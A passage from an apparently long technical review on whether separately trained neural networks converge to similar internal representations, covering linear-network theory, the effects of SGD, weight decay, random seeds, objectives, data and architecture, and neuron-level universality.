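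Trained networks did not behave as the theorem predicts. Shi and colleagues trained networks with the two losses on 500,000 images from CIFAR-5m, a large dataset in the style of CIFAR-10. By the standard they had set in advance, all 64 pairs of networks disagreed even on which inputs were neighbours. The best order-preserving stretch of the distances removed only about 15% of the mismatch that remained after a change of scale and a constant shift. The same analysis removed all of the mismatch when they applied it to distances altered exactly as the theorem describes, so it could detect the effect. The networks' distances therefore differed in order as well as size. Limited data and incomplete training may explain some of this, since the theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect training.

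## Can networks meet the same objective with different internals?

The identifiability theorems guarantee only that two networks with identical outputs have last hidden layers related by an invertible linear map, and such a map can change which inputs are neighbours. This would hardly matter if training always produced the same version of the hidden layer, but whether it does depends on the training procedure. The clearest evidence comes from networks simple enough to solve exactly.

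### How the readout can undo a change

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by one matrix to get the hidden representation, and multiplies that by another matrix, the readout, to get the output:

$$h = W_1 x, \qquad \hat{y} = W_2 h$$

For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden representation from $h$ to $Qh$ but leaves every output the same, so any loss that depends only on outputs also stays the same.

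Suppose the task is to return a pair of numbers unchanged, and the training inputs are $a = (0,0)$, $b = (3,0)$ and $c = (0,1)$. One perfect solution sets both matrices to the identity. Another uses $Q = \mathrm{diag}(1, 10)$, which makes the second hidden neuron ten times as active and its readout weight a tenth as large.

| Input | Hidden layer, $Q$ = identity | Hidden layer, $Q$ = diag(1, 10) | Output of both networks |
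|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| $b$ | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| $c$ | (0, 1) | (0, 10) | (0, 1) |

The nearest neighbour of $a$ is $c$ in the first network, at distance 1, and $b$ in the other, at distance 3. Linear CKA between the two hidden layers is about 0.43. The networks agree on every input, including those outside the training set, so no accuracy test could distinguish them.

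Weight decay does distinguish the two networks, because it penalises the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 4 for the identity and $1 + 100 + 1 + 0.01 = 102.01$ for the other network. No perfect solution has a sum below 4, and those that reach it differ only by a rotation or reflection, so they all have the same distances between inputs. A little weight decay is therefore enough to determine these distances, which the task loss alone does not.

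### Four classes of solution

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every choice of weights that minimises squared error in a two-layer linear network, for any training data. They assumed no learning algorithm, so their results describe which solutions exist, not which ones training finds. They sorted the solutions into four classes by what else the weights minimise. In the table, $X$ holds the training inputs and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of squared entries.

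| Class | What it minimises besides the training error | Only one possible kernel? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | The overall map, $\lVert W_2W_1 \rVert^2$ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activations and readout weights, $\lVert W_1X \rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2$ | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | All weights, $\lVert W_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2$ | Yes |

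General linear and least-squares solutions allow almost any hidden layer. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a task that required linking items to their places in a hierarchy. They found a perfect solution in which the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. The network's kernel did not reflect the hierarchy at all. Hidden layers in these general solutions can also carry properties of the input that the task doesn't need, as long as the readout cancels them.

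The other two classes each have a unique kernel, but the two kernels usually differ. In the example with three inputs, the minimum weight-norm solution puts $b$ at distance 3 from $a$, while the minimum representation-norm solution puts it at distance 1.73. Both put $c$ at distance 1. The distances to $b$ differ because $b$ produces a large activation, and if activations count towards the total being minimized, shrinking that activation and enlarging the readout weight reduces the total. The two kernels are sure to match only when the inputs vary equally in all directions.

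Similar hidden layers are also weak evidence that two networks compute the same function. Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. The accuracy of the predictions depended more on which classes of solution they compared than on whether the two networks computed the same function.

### Which kinds of robustness constrain the hidden layer

In practice, networks rarely learn arbitrary representations, and the ones they learn often reflect the task. Braun and colleagues asked whether a practical advantage might explain this.

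Doing well on new data can't explain it, because the error on any input depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which $Q$ doesn't change. Resistance to input noise can't explain it either, because random noise adds a loss proportional to $\lVert W_2W_1 \rVert^2$, which depends on the same product. This added loss favours least-squares solutions, but their hidden layers can still take almost any form.

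Noise in the weights is different because it affects each layer separately. The activation passing through a readout weight multiplies any error in that weight, and the readout weights multiply any error in the layer before. With suitably scaled noise levels, the added loss is proportional to

$$\lVert W_1X \rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2$$

plus a constant. Minimum representation-norm solutions are exactly the ones that make this smallest. In the example, the sum is 12 for the identity, 110.01 for $Q = \mathrm{diag}(1,10)$ and 8 for the best solution.

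Of the three advantages, only robustness to weight noise ties the hidden layer to the task. But a trained network's weights normally stay fixed, so this robustness explains real representations only if training has a similar effect. Braun and colleagues suggest that it might, for example through regularisation that favours small weights, but caution that this would be a bias of particular methods rather than a general principle.

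### How stochastic gradient descent can select one representation

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time and takes steps of finite size, may have such a bias. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* relies on SGD to prove that two different deep linear networks reach matching representations. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) first proved this theorem in *Neural Thermodynamics* and attributed the match to SGD.

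With infinitely small steps, training would follow the slope of the loss exactly. With finite steps it follows, approximately, the slope of a modified function:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + c\,\eta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla \ell \rVert^2$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $\nabla\ell$ is its gradient, $\eta$ is the step size and $c$ is a constant. The extra term penalises weights at which single examples still have large gradients. The theorem assumes that the labels contain random noise, so this term stays above zero even at a minimum of the loss, where the gradients of individual examples average to zero but are not all zero.

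The proof runs as follows:

1. Start from weights that minimise the loss, and insert an invertible $Q$ between two neighbouring layers, as in the two-layer example. The result is another minimum. The kernel keeps its shape only if $Q$ is a rotation, a reflection or a uniform scaling, so almost all minima disagree with each other.
2. The outputs don't depend on $Q$, but the gradients do. Larger hidden activations mean larger gradients for the weights after them. The readout weights must then be smaller, which means smaller gradients for the weights before them.
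3. The penalty is lowest where these two effects balance, and this happens at only one arrangement of the hidden layer, up to rotation.
4. The equations for the balance point are the same for every hidden layer in both networks. They don't involve the linear transformation that distinguishes one network's inputs from the other's, except through an overall scale. Every hidden layer of one network therefore matches every hidden layer of the other.

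For the two-layer example, suppose that both outputs have independent noise of equal size. The penalty is then proportional to

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert^2$$

This is a weighted version of the penalty from weight noise, and it selects the same arrangement as the minimum representation-norm solution, up to scale, with $b$ 1.73 times as far from $a$ as $c$ is. Changing the input's units doesn't alter the shape of this arrangement, because the input appears only through its average squared length, which affects only the scale of the hidden layer.

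Ziyin and colleagues credit convergence to the training algorithm rather than to the three pressures that Huh and colleagues proposed. In Ziyin and colleagues' model, the loss by itself permits almost unlimited disagreement. The three pressures don't favor one minimum over another, because all the minima compute the same function. They therefore do the same tasks equally well and are equally simple as functions, and the same network can produce all of them.

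### When the selection fails

The theorem describes where training would end with very small steps and unlimited time. A real run may stop before such a weak penalty has had much effect. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* also lists six ways the agreement can break down and adds a seventh in a footnote.

Some features of training can keep networks from reaching the same internals. If the training steps are infinitely small, the penalty disappears and the initial weights influence the result. Training may also stall at a saddle point, a flat place in the loss that is not a minimum. In these networks, saddle points correspond to cruder versions of the target function. If the steps are too large, SGD can overshoot the solution where the networks agree and fail to settle there, because the loss sometimes curves sharply around it. Weight decay adds a competing penalty that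 can make their internals differ.

The remaining conditions concern the data. Each network may receive information relevant to the labels that the other lacks. The labels must match, because the theorem allows any invertible linear change of the inputs but not of the labels. Measuring one output in different units should therefore change the hidden layer, but no experiment had yet confirmed this prediction. Finally, the network's remaining errors must be independent of its inputs. This is probably the hardest condition to meet in practice. An image classifier, for example, usually makes larger errors on some kinds of image than on others.

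### How initial weights can determine distances

Shi and colleagues studied what happens without the SGD penalty, using a linear autoencoder. This two-layer linear network uses an encoder $E$ to compress its input into a narrow hidden layer and a readout $W$ to reconstruct the input from that layer.

They proved that under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the matrix $EE^\top - W^\top W$ never changes. The reason is easiest to see with a single hidden neuron, with weight $w$ before it and $v$ after it. The loss depends only on the product $vw$. If $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to that product, then $w$ changes at the rate $-gv$ and $v$ at the rate $-gw$, so

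$$\frac{d}{dt}(w^2 - v^2) = -2gvw + 2gvw = 0$$

Suppose the best product $wv$ is 1. A run that starts with $w^2 - v^2 = 0$ can end at $w = v = 1$. A run that starts with a difference of 3 keeps that difference, so it can end at $w = 1.82$ and $v = 0.55$. With several neurons, the initial imbalance stretches some directions of the hidden layer more than others, which changes the relative distances between inputs.

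More data can't correct this, because the amount of stretching depends on the initial weights, not the data. Shi and colleagues proved that two such runs from independent random starts have a CKA below 1 with probability one. Given the same training sample, the two networks do keep the same directions of the input and discard the rest, but they place the inputs at different distances from each other.

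Weight decay forces $EE^\top$ to equal $W^\top W$ at every minimum, which leaves only one possible kernel for a given sample. Tying the weights, so that the readout is the transpose of the encoder, also leaves only one.

To test the theorem, Shi and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16 inputs and four hidden neurons. Each run had its own random start and, unless the data were unlimited, its own training sample. Two runs agreed on neighbours if they shared, on average, at least 95% of each test input's ten nearest neighbours, and they agreed on CKA if the score was at least 0.99. With 256, 4,096 or 65,536 examples and no regulariser, 0 of 48 pairs agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA. With weight decay, at least 47 of 48 pairs agreed on all three at the two larger sizes. With only 256 examples, no pair agreed on neighbours under any training procedure, so weight decay needs enough data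 to produce that agreement.

The table gives how many of the 500 pairs agreed when the researchers trained on the exact distribution, which amounts to unlimited data. Adam is a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

| Training procedure | Neighbours | Distances, up to scale | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no regulariser | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adam, small batches | 13 | 0 | 172 |
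| SGD, small batches | 164 | 12 | 322 |
| Gradient descent with weight decay, tied weights or small initial weights | at least 488 | at least 488 | at least 488 |

Ziyin and colleagues' theorem does not cover the SGD result, so the two do not conflict. The theorem does not apply because an autoencoder's remaining error is the part of the input that it discards, and so depends on the input. SGD did reduce the uneven stretching, but not enough for reliable agreement. In the median run with very small steps and no regulariser, the squared stretch of the most stretched hidden direction was 4.66 times that of the least stretched. With SGD, the ratio was 1.19.

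### Why weight decay can unite networks or separate them

Whether weight decay makes networks' internal representations agree depends on how their inputs are related. Shi and colleagues found that it does when the inputs are in the same form, but Ziyin and colleagues proved that it destroys agreement when the inputs differ by a linear transformation.

In the earlier example with three inputs, both coordinates could be in metres. If a second network receives the same data with the second coordinate in centimetres, $c$ becomes (0, 100), but the outputs must still be in metres. Setting $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$ and $W_2$ to the identity would keep the original hidden layer, with a sum of squared weights of about 3. But sharing the conversion between the layers is better. If both matrices are $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.1)$, the outputs are still correct and the sum is only 2.02.

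The hidden representation of $c$ is then (0, 10), the same as $Q = \mathrm{diag}(1,10)$ produced earlier. Weight decay leads to that arrangement when one coordinate is in centimetres, but not when both are in metres. The two networks perform the same task on the same data with the smallest possible weights, yet the nearest neighbour of $a$ differs between them.

A formula in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* covers deeper networks, in a simplified case where the matrices commute. Let $Z$ be the transformation of the inputs, $V$ the target function and $D$ the number of layers. With weak weight decay, layer $i$ represents the original input $x$ as

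$$h^{(i)} = V^{i/D} Z^{(D-i)/D} x$$

up to rotation. If two networks have the same $Z$ and the same depth, their corresponding layers match, as Shi and colleagues found. If $Z$ differs, the hidden layers generally differ too, and the difference is largest near the input.

The experiments by Ziyin and colleagues fit this account. They trained pairs of small networks, some linear and some nonlinear, and multiplied one network's inputs by a random matrix. Under strong weight decay, the similarity between the two hidden layers disappeared with both SGD and Adam. They did not test pairs with untransformed inputs under strong weight decay, so the result does not conflict with the autoencoder findings. If the same holds in larger networks, weight decay could help explain why networks trained on the same dataset from different seeds learn similar representations, but it would not explain well why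 vision and language models resemble each other.

### How much carries over to nonlinear networks

Most networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, often ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero. With ReLU, the readout can no longer undo every $Q$, but it can still undo a positive rescaling of single neurons. Since $\mathrm{diag}(1,10)$ is such a rescaling, the example with three inputs works unchanged in a ReLU network. Duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies also preserves the network's output, as does adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero.

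Braun and colleagues used exact changes of this kind to remove the visible task structure from the kernel of a network that classifies handwritten digits, without changing any output. In a looser test, they required only that the predicted labels on the training set stay the same, and they could then arrange the hidden representations of 1,024 digits into a picture of two elephants. Rescaling, duplicating or adding neurons left the test error unchanged but made the network more sensitive to weight noise, much as in the linear case. The researchers made these changes by hand, so the results show that the objective permits such internals, but not that training is likely to produce them.

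In transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, some pairs of weight matrices have no nonlinearity between them. For example, an attention layer, which determines how much each word draws on every other word, computes its scores from the product of two matrices. In the layer's basic form, inserting any invertible matrix $Q$ and its inverse between the two leaves the scores unchanged. Transformers therefore have the full freedom of the linear example, but only within such pairs.

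The evidence that SGD selects agreeing solutions is weaker for nonlinear networks. Ziyin and colleagues trained two six-layer networks on handwritten digits, with one network's inputs multiplied by a random matrix, and found that every pair of layers came to match. This held for linear networks and for networks with tanh, a smooth nonlinearity. But tanh is almost linear for small activations, and they trained with Adam, not plain SGD. In pretrained vision transformers, they found only partial similarity. They measured it with CKA on 300 images, and with so few images, wide layers can inflate the score. They say a major limitation of their theory is its focus on exact symmetries, such as the freedom to insert $Q$.

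Shi and colleagues ran a more informative test on CIFAR-5m. They trained image classifiers that ended in two linear layers with nine hidden neurons between them, so the last layer could undo any invertible linear change to those neurons. Separate runs also differed in their outputs, so the researchers used the largest output mismatch among 24 pairs of trial runs as the standard for the hidden layer.

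With 250,000 training images and weight decay on the two linear layers, all 96 pairs of runs met this standard on all nine measures. Without weight decay, only 65 pairs met it for distances and 73 for CKA. All 96 still met it for neighbours, where Shi and colleagues had predicted that agreement would be unreliable. But the neighbour test was very lenient, because the outputs of two runs shared on average only 19% of their ten nearest neighbours, and the hidden layers could pass by sharing about 16%.

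The theorem about initial weights also explains less in the classifiers than in the autoencoder. The classifiers' optimiser used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and momentum created most of the imbalance during training. When Shi and colleagues trained the two linear layers by gradient flow instead, the imbalance added only about a fifth as much to the mismatch in distances. Starting from small weights had worked as well as weight decay in the autoencoder, but in the classifiers it brought only 82 of 96 pairs within the standard for distances.

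Without weight decay, the mismatch in distances was only about a tenth larger in the hidden layer than in the outputs, and about three quarters of that excess came from a stretch shared by all the runs. Trained networks do change internally in ways that preserve their outputs, but in this network most of the disagreement between runs also appeared in the outputs.

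## Do objective, data, architecture or random seed control likeness?

In a small linear network, a researcher can calculate how weight decay or the initial weights affect the hidden layer. In larger networks, researchers can find out what makes them alike only by comparing networks that differ in known ways. Some studies are controlled experiments, which train networks that differ in only one factor. Others are observational and compare public models, which usually differ in several ways. Observational studies cover much larger and more capable networks, but if one group of models is more alike than another, any of the differences between the groups could be the reason.

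### Changing only the random seed

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies each of two small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Copies of the same network processed the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. The copies reached almost the same accuracy (84.4% to 85.9% for one architecture). The researchers then compared them by RSA on 1,000 test images. For each pair of copies, they correlated the distances between image representations and squared the correlation to get the share of variance the two copies had in common.

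The copies were very similar in the first layer but less so in deeper ones. In the least consistent layers, the shared variance was 44% for one architecture and 71% for the other. Among ten copies of AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, the lowest shared variance was 62%. The distance measure also affects the result. The 44% was measured with correlation distance, while Euclidean distance gives 74% for the same layer.

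For comparison, Mehrer and colleagues also trained networks on entirely separate photographs of the same categories. For networks of this size, changing the photographs produced about as much difference as changing the random initial weights.

Most of the disagreement was within categories, such as how one cat relates to another. The networks shared 88% of the variance in the average positions of the ten categories, compared with 44% for individual images. Mehrer and colleagues point out that the task only requires the network to keep the categories apart, so it leaves the arrangement inside each category open. The training procedure partly constrained that arrangement, as the shared variance for individual images rose from 44% to as much as 65% with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training.

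Agreement in the last layer was highest after the first pass through the data and fell as accuracy improved. Networks that have learned very little may agree because they have all learned the same crude distinctions, so this result does not necessarily contradict the idea that better networks are more alike.

Something like this happens in language models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds of each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They measured how far two runs' predictions for the next token differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and found four phases:

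1. Until about step 16 of training, all runs give every token nearly the same probability, so their predictions are similar.
2. From step 16 to 256, the runs quickly become more alike. They are learning how common each token is, mostly without regard to context.
3. From step 256 to about 2,000, they start to use context, and their predictions move apart.
4. After that, they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do this faster, while the smallest end up about as different as they were at the start.

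The loss fell throughout, so during the third phase the runs all got better at predicting text but became less similar to each other. Runs can approach the same solution by different routes and still grow less similar for a while.

By the end of training, the runs agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the". They agreed less on rare words than they had before training. This supports the idea that scale and plentiful data make networks more alike, but the evidence covers only outputs and networks of up to 410 million weights.

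*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) compared the internal representations of small transformers trained on an artificial grammar with 30 random seeds. Networks trained first on part of the grammar and then on the whole ended up with representations more similar to one another, as measured by CKA, than networks trained on the whole grammar from the start. The effect appeared with two layers but not with four. The order of the training data can therefore affect how similar the representations become, at least in very small networks.

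*Logic Before Language* (2026) trained a language model from three random seeds and computed CKA between the layers within each network. The patterns of similarity between layers were almost identical across seeds, with correlations above 0.99. However, this method doesn't compare one network's representations with another's. Representations in two networks could change sharply at the same depth and still be quite different from each other.

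### Changing the images or the labels

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and varied the share of training examples they had in common from none to all. The pairs included image classifiers, image autoencoders and small language models. CKA generally rose with the share of common examples, both on test data like the training data and on unfamiliar data. The main exceptions were among the autoencoders.

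They then trained both networks in each pair on the same images but varied the labels. Each image contained a coloured shape and a digit. In the pairs whose tasks overlapped least, one network named the shape and the other the digit. In the middle group, the tasks shared one attribute. For example, one network named the shape and digit, and the other the shape and colour. In the last group, both networks named all three. CKA rose with the overlap between tasks.

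Strictly, this experiment varied only the labels, and every classifier minimised the same loss, though Li, Vu and colleagues describe it as varying the training objective. It shows that networks with the same loss, architecture and training images can still become more or less alike depending on which labels they are trained to predict.

An important flaw in the experiment is that the tasks became more demanding as they became more similar. The networks that named only shapes or digits had 8 or 10 classes to tell apart, while those that named everything had 800. A demanding task may leave fewer good solutions, whether or not the other network shares it. A pair of networks that both named only the shape would have helped to separate the effect of sharing a task from the effect of how demanding it is, but the experiment had no such pair.

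In a third experiment, the networks were trained on some of the same classes, with the same images in those classes. CKA again usually rose as the overlap grew, but it fell for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet when the test images were of the kind seen in training.

To compare the three experiments, Li, Vu and colleagues calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA. It was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared labels and 0.747 for both together. Mutual information measures how well overlap predicts CKA, not how much CKA rises with overlap, so a small but regular effect can score higher than a large, noisy one. The higher figure for labels therefore doesn't show that labels matter more than images, and it comes from a single dataset and architecture.

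### Changing the objective

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, came closer to changing the objective alone. They trained small transformers with identical architectures on an artificial language. One learned to predict the next word and another to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. Both learned their tasks well, but their tables of distances had a correlation of only about 0.08 in each of the two hidden layers. A third network, trained on both tasks, was more similar to each of the other two, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.54.

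For a rough comparison, the 44% shared variance between seeds in the CIFAR-10 experiment corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. Changing the objective therefore seems able to matter much more than changing the seed, although the two experiments used very different networks. Yang and colleagues caution that their networks also differed in training inputs and feedback, because the two objectives require different material.

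Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for matched comparisons among 162 vision models, most of them public. They broke down each model's similarities between 22,248 photographs of objects into 50 dimensions, such as one that groups animals or red things. They scored each dimension by how closely it matched a dimension in each of the other models, correcting for chance. A model's universality is the average score of its dimensions.

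The collection included 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks, such as classifying objects, estimating depth or removing noise. The type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation in universality within this group, and classifying objects or scenes produced the most universal dimensions. However, average universality for the different types of task was only 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full collection.

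Other comparisons found no statistically significant effect of the objective. One covered nine vision transformers, each trained on the same images with one of three objectives, and another covered ten self-supervised networks. With so few models, even a fairly large effect could go undetected. Mahner and colleagues concluded that no single factor accounts for universality. This is a reasonable summary of their results, but it doesn't mean that these factors don't matter.

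Universality is also an average over the whole collection, so it doesn't show which models resemble each other. In a collection split evenly between convolutional networks and transformers, each model might match only models of its own kind. Architecture would then completely determine which models are alike, but both kinds would have the same universality.

### How much depends on the test inputs?

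All these scores depend on the inputs used to compare the networks. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave language models 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and truthfulness. Among 14 models, the average CKA was 0.897 on hard problems, which at most four of them solved, and 0.830 on easy problems, which at least ten solved. For mathematics the order reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

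Usama and Chang interpret the overall result as evidence against the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts that models are most alike where they understand the world best. With only about 200 problems per group, wide layers may have inflated the CKA scores, but nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems (0.645 against 0.584). The result is observational, and hard and easy problems may differ in ways other than difficulty.

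Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, asked whether models' similarity on one set of images predicts their similarity on another. They compared 64 pretrained vision models: 30 supervised (trained with labels), 20 self-supervised (trained on images alone) and 14 image-text models such as CLIP. The 23 test datasets ranged from everyday objects, flowers and cars to satellite pictures and medical scans.

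They measured consistency as follows:

1. Take one dataset and compute linear CKA for every pair of models. With 64 models, this gives 2,016 scores.
2. Do the same with a second dataset.
3. Compute the correlation between the two lists of scores. It is high if the pairs that are relatively similar on the first dataset are also relatively similar on the second.
4. Repeat this for all 253 pairs of datasets.

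Similarity on one dataset predicts similarity on another fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124), but not for every kind of image. For example, similarities measured on medical images or photographs of aircraft correlated poorly with those measured on almost every other dataset.

Ciernik and colleagues then repeated the calculation for subsets of the models. Pairs of self-supervised models had the most consistent similarities, and pairs of one image-text and one supervised model had the least consistent. Architecture made little difference. Size mattered somewhat more than architecture but less than the objective, with models of similar size more consistent than models of different sizes. The objective remained the main factor when they used RSA or a version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours.

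### Why stable similarity is not high similarity

The study's main finding concerns how stable the similarity between models' representations is from one dataset to another. Bangachev and colleagues instead cite the study as showing that models with similar objectives have more similar representations, which is a claim about the level of similarity.

Suppose three pairs of models have CKA scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on photographs of flowers, and the same scores on satellite pictures. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, so the similarities are perfectly consistent, but the models in each pair are not very similar. Now suppose the scores are 0.90, 0.92 and 0.91 on flowers and 0.91, 0.90 and 0.92 on satellite pictures. The models in every pair are very similar on both datasets, but the correlation is −0.5.

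The level of similarity and its consistency were also separate in the actual models. Image-text models were the most similar to each other, while self-supervised models were less similar but more consistent. The study does contain some evidence that the objective is related to the level of similarity. Models with the same kind of objective tended to form clusters, whereas there were no obvious clusters by architecture or size.

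The second example also suggests a less interesting explanation for the main result. When scores are close together, small changes can reorder them and lower the correlation. Self-supervised models learn from very different tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles, filling in hidden patches and recognising two views of the same picture, so some pairs are likely to be much more alike than others on any dataset, which keeps the order stable. Ciernik and colleagues mention this variety as a possible reason for the high consistency, which would mean that self-supervised models may be consistent partly because their objectives differ.

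A more controlled check used six reference models, one ResNet-50 and one large vision transformer for each of the three kinds of objective. For all six, similarities to the self-supervised models were the most consistent, which makes architecture an unlikely explanation. But the group of self-supervised models was just as varied as before, and the reference models still differed in their training data.

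Training data had a clear effect in another check that held the objective fixed. Ciernik and colleagues compared versions of four convolutional architectures trained on ImageNet with versions trained on Places. The Places versions had more consistent similarities. But four models form only six pairs, so each correlation uses only six scores.

Huh and colleagues proposed that more capable models have more similar representations, but whether this holds also depends on the test images. On datasets limited to one category, such as flowers or pets, models with similar accuracy usually had similar representations, but on ImageNet many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar ones. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that networks can classify varied photographs in more ways, because they can use the background as well as the object.

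### Does architecture matter?

The evidence on architecture is mixed. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) reports that architecture is the main predictor of similarity among a set of public vision models. Transformers formed a tight cluster and convolutional networks a looser one, by both CKA and Procrustes similarity. The transformers included image classifiers, self-supervised models and models trained with captions, so a shared objective can't easily explain their similarity.

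*MOSAIC* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about models that analyse microscope images of tissue. Models with the same kind of objective were more alike than models with different kinds, in all six groups of models and by all seven measures. Architecture had a less consistent effect. The only two models with exactly the same architecture were less alike than other pairs by several measures. But in one dataset, the only supervised model was also the only purely convolutional one, so the comparison there couldn't fully separate the effect of objective from that of architecture.

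For language models, the answer depends on how similarity is measured. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models that read text only from left to right with FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions. The three were more similar to each other than to FLAN-T5 by CKA, but not by mutual nearest neighbours. The sample is tiny, and the paper notes that architecture and objective tend to go with particular kinds of training data.

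In a matched comparison, Mahner and colleagues examined 64 models of four architectural types, all trained to classify the same ImageNet photographs, and found that architecture had no significant effect on universality. The full collection has about twice as many convolutional networks as transformers, so if the two types had learned completely different representations, the convolutional networks would probably have scored higher on universality, though a partial difference might not have shown up this way.

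Untrained networks help isolate the effect of architecture, because they haven't learned anything. Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and inferred that much of the apparent convergence comes from architecture. But wide layers can score that high by chance when the comparison uses at most 800 inputs. In Mahner and colleagues' study, untrained networks scored close to the minimum after a correction for chance. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which compares how representations shift from one input to another, also found almost no similarity between untrained networks. Architecture alone therefore seems unlikely to produce the likeness, though it may still influence what networks learn.

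The world models that Li, Ma and colleagues trained fit this possibility. The version with a ResNet encoder remained the least similar even when the researchers used a different reference model or trained for up to 50 passes through the data. However, the encoders had also been pretrained on different data with different objectives.

### What the designs can separate

| Factor | Study | Design | Effect |
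|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Mehrer and colleagues | Controlled | Shared variance falls to between 44% and 71% in the least consistent layers |
| Random seed | Fehlauer and colleagues | Controlled, outputs only | Runs converge, diverge and reconverge, except the smallest models |
| Training examples | Li, Vu and colleagues | Controlled | CKA usually rises with shared examples |
| Labels | Li, Vu and colleagues | Controlled, but the number of classes also changes | CKA rises as tasks overlap |
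| Objective | Yang and colleagues | Mostly controlled, but training inputs also differ | Correlation of about 0.08 between the two objectives |
| Task | Mahner and colleagues | Matched existing models | Accounts for about 60% of the variation in universality within one group |
| Objective | Ciernik and colleagues | Observational | Self-supervised models have the most stable similarities |
| Architecture | *The Triangle of Similarity* | Observational | Models cluster by architecture |
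| Architecture | *MOSAIC* | Observational | Less regular effect than the objective |
| Architecture | Mahner and colleagues | Matched existing models | No significant effect on universality |
| Test inputs | Ciernik and colleagues | Same models, different images | Average correlation of 0.756 between datasets |
| Test inputs | Usama and Chang | Same models, different problems | CKA of 0.897 on hard problems and 0.830 on easy ones |

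Objective and training data are the hardest factors to separate in public models. In Ciernik and colleagues' collection, the models with the largest training sets were all image-text models, and the models trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, were all supervised. No image-text model was trained on either version of ImageNet. A difference between image-text and supervised models could therefore come from the loss, the captions or the photographs. Adding more public models won't help if they repeat the same combinations. To separate the factors, researchers would have to train each kind of architecture with each objective on each dataset, which is affordable for small networks but very expensive for the largest.

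Even that would leave out training data, the factor that matters most to the Platonic hypothesis. Large models learn from many of the same web pages, and *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* acknowledges that fully independent training data is unattainable at this scale. Two such models could be alike because they learned from the same documents or because different documents describe the same world, and comparing public models can't fully separate the two explanations.

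## Do separately trained networks learn the same features and algorithms?

Whole-layer similarity scores can't show whether two networks detect the same features or follow the same steps, so some researchers compare networks piece by piece. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on similar tasks form the same features and circuits. A circuit is a small group of connected neurons that carries out one part of a computation. Their evidence came from image networks, where curve detectors, for example, appeared in the early layers of many models.

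If the hypothesis is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of circuits and consult it whenever they study a new network. Otherwise, what they learn from analyzing one network may not apply to the next.

### Matching neurons one by one

The most direct test is to look for pairs of neurons that respond to the same inputs. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) did this with eight vision models that had different architectures and objectives, five that analyse images and three that generate them. It recorded each neuron's response at every position in 1,600 generated images. Two neurons matched if each was among the five in its own network that correlated most strongly with the other. For each generator, the study kept the neurons that had a match in every analysing model and grouped near-duplicates. This typically left about 50 shared concepts, such as a head, an object's outline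 or the colour red.

The matches were also useful in practice. The researchers gave one model a photograph of a dog, then adjusted the input of a cat generator until its neurons reproduced the responses of their partners in the first model. The generator produced a cat in the dog's pose.

Still, 50 concepts are few for networks with thousands of neurons. The definition is also relative, because two neurons can be each other's best available match even if they respond quite differently.

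Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, set an absolute standard and changed as little as possible between networks. They compared five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four, using 100 million tokens of text. To allow for chance matches, they subtracted a baseline, the highest correlation with random mixtures of a layer's neurons. The result is the neuron's excess correlation:

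$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{m} \left( \max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{(m)} \right)$$

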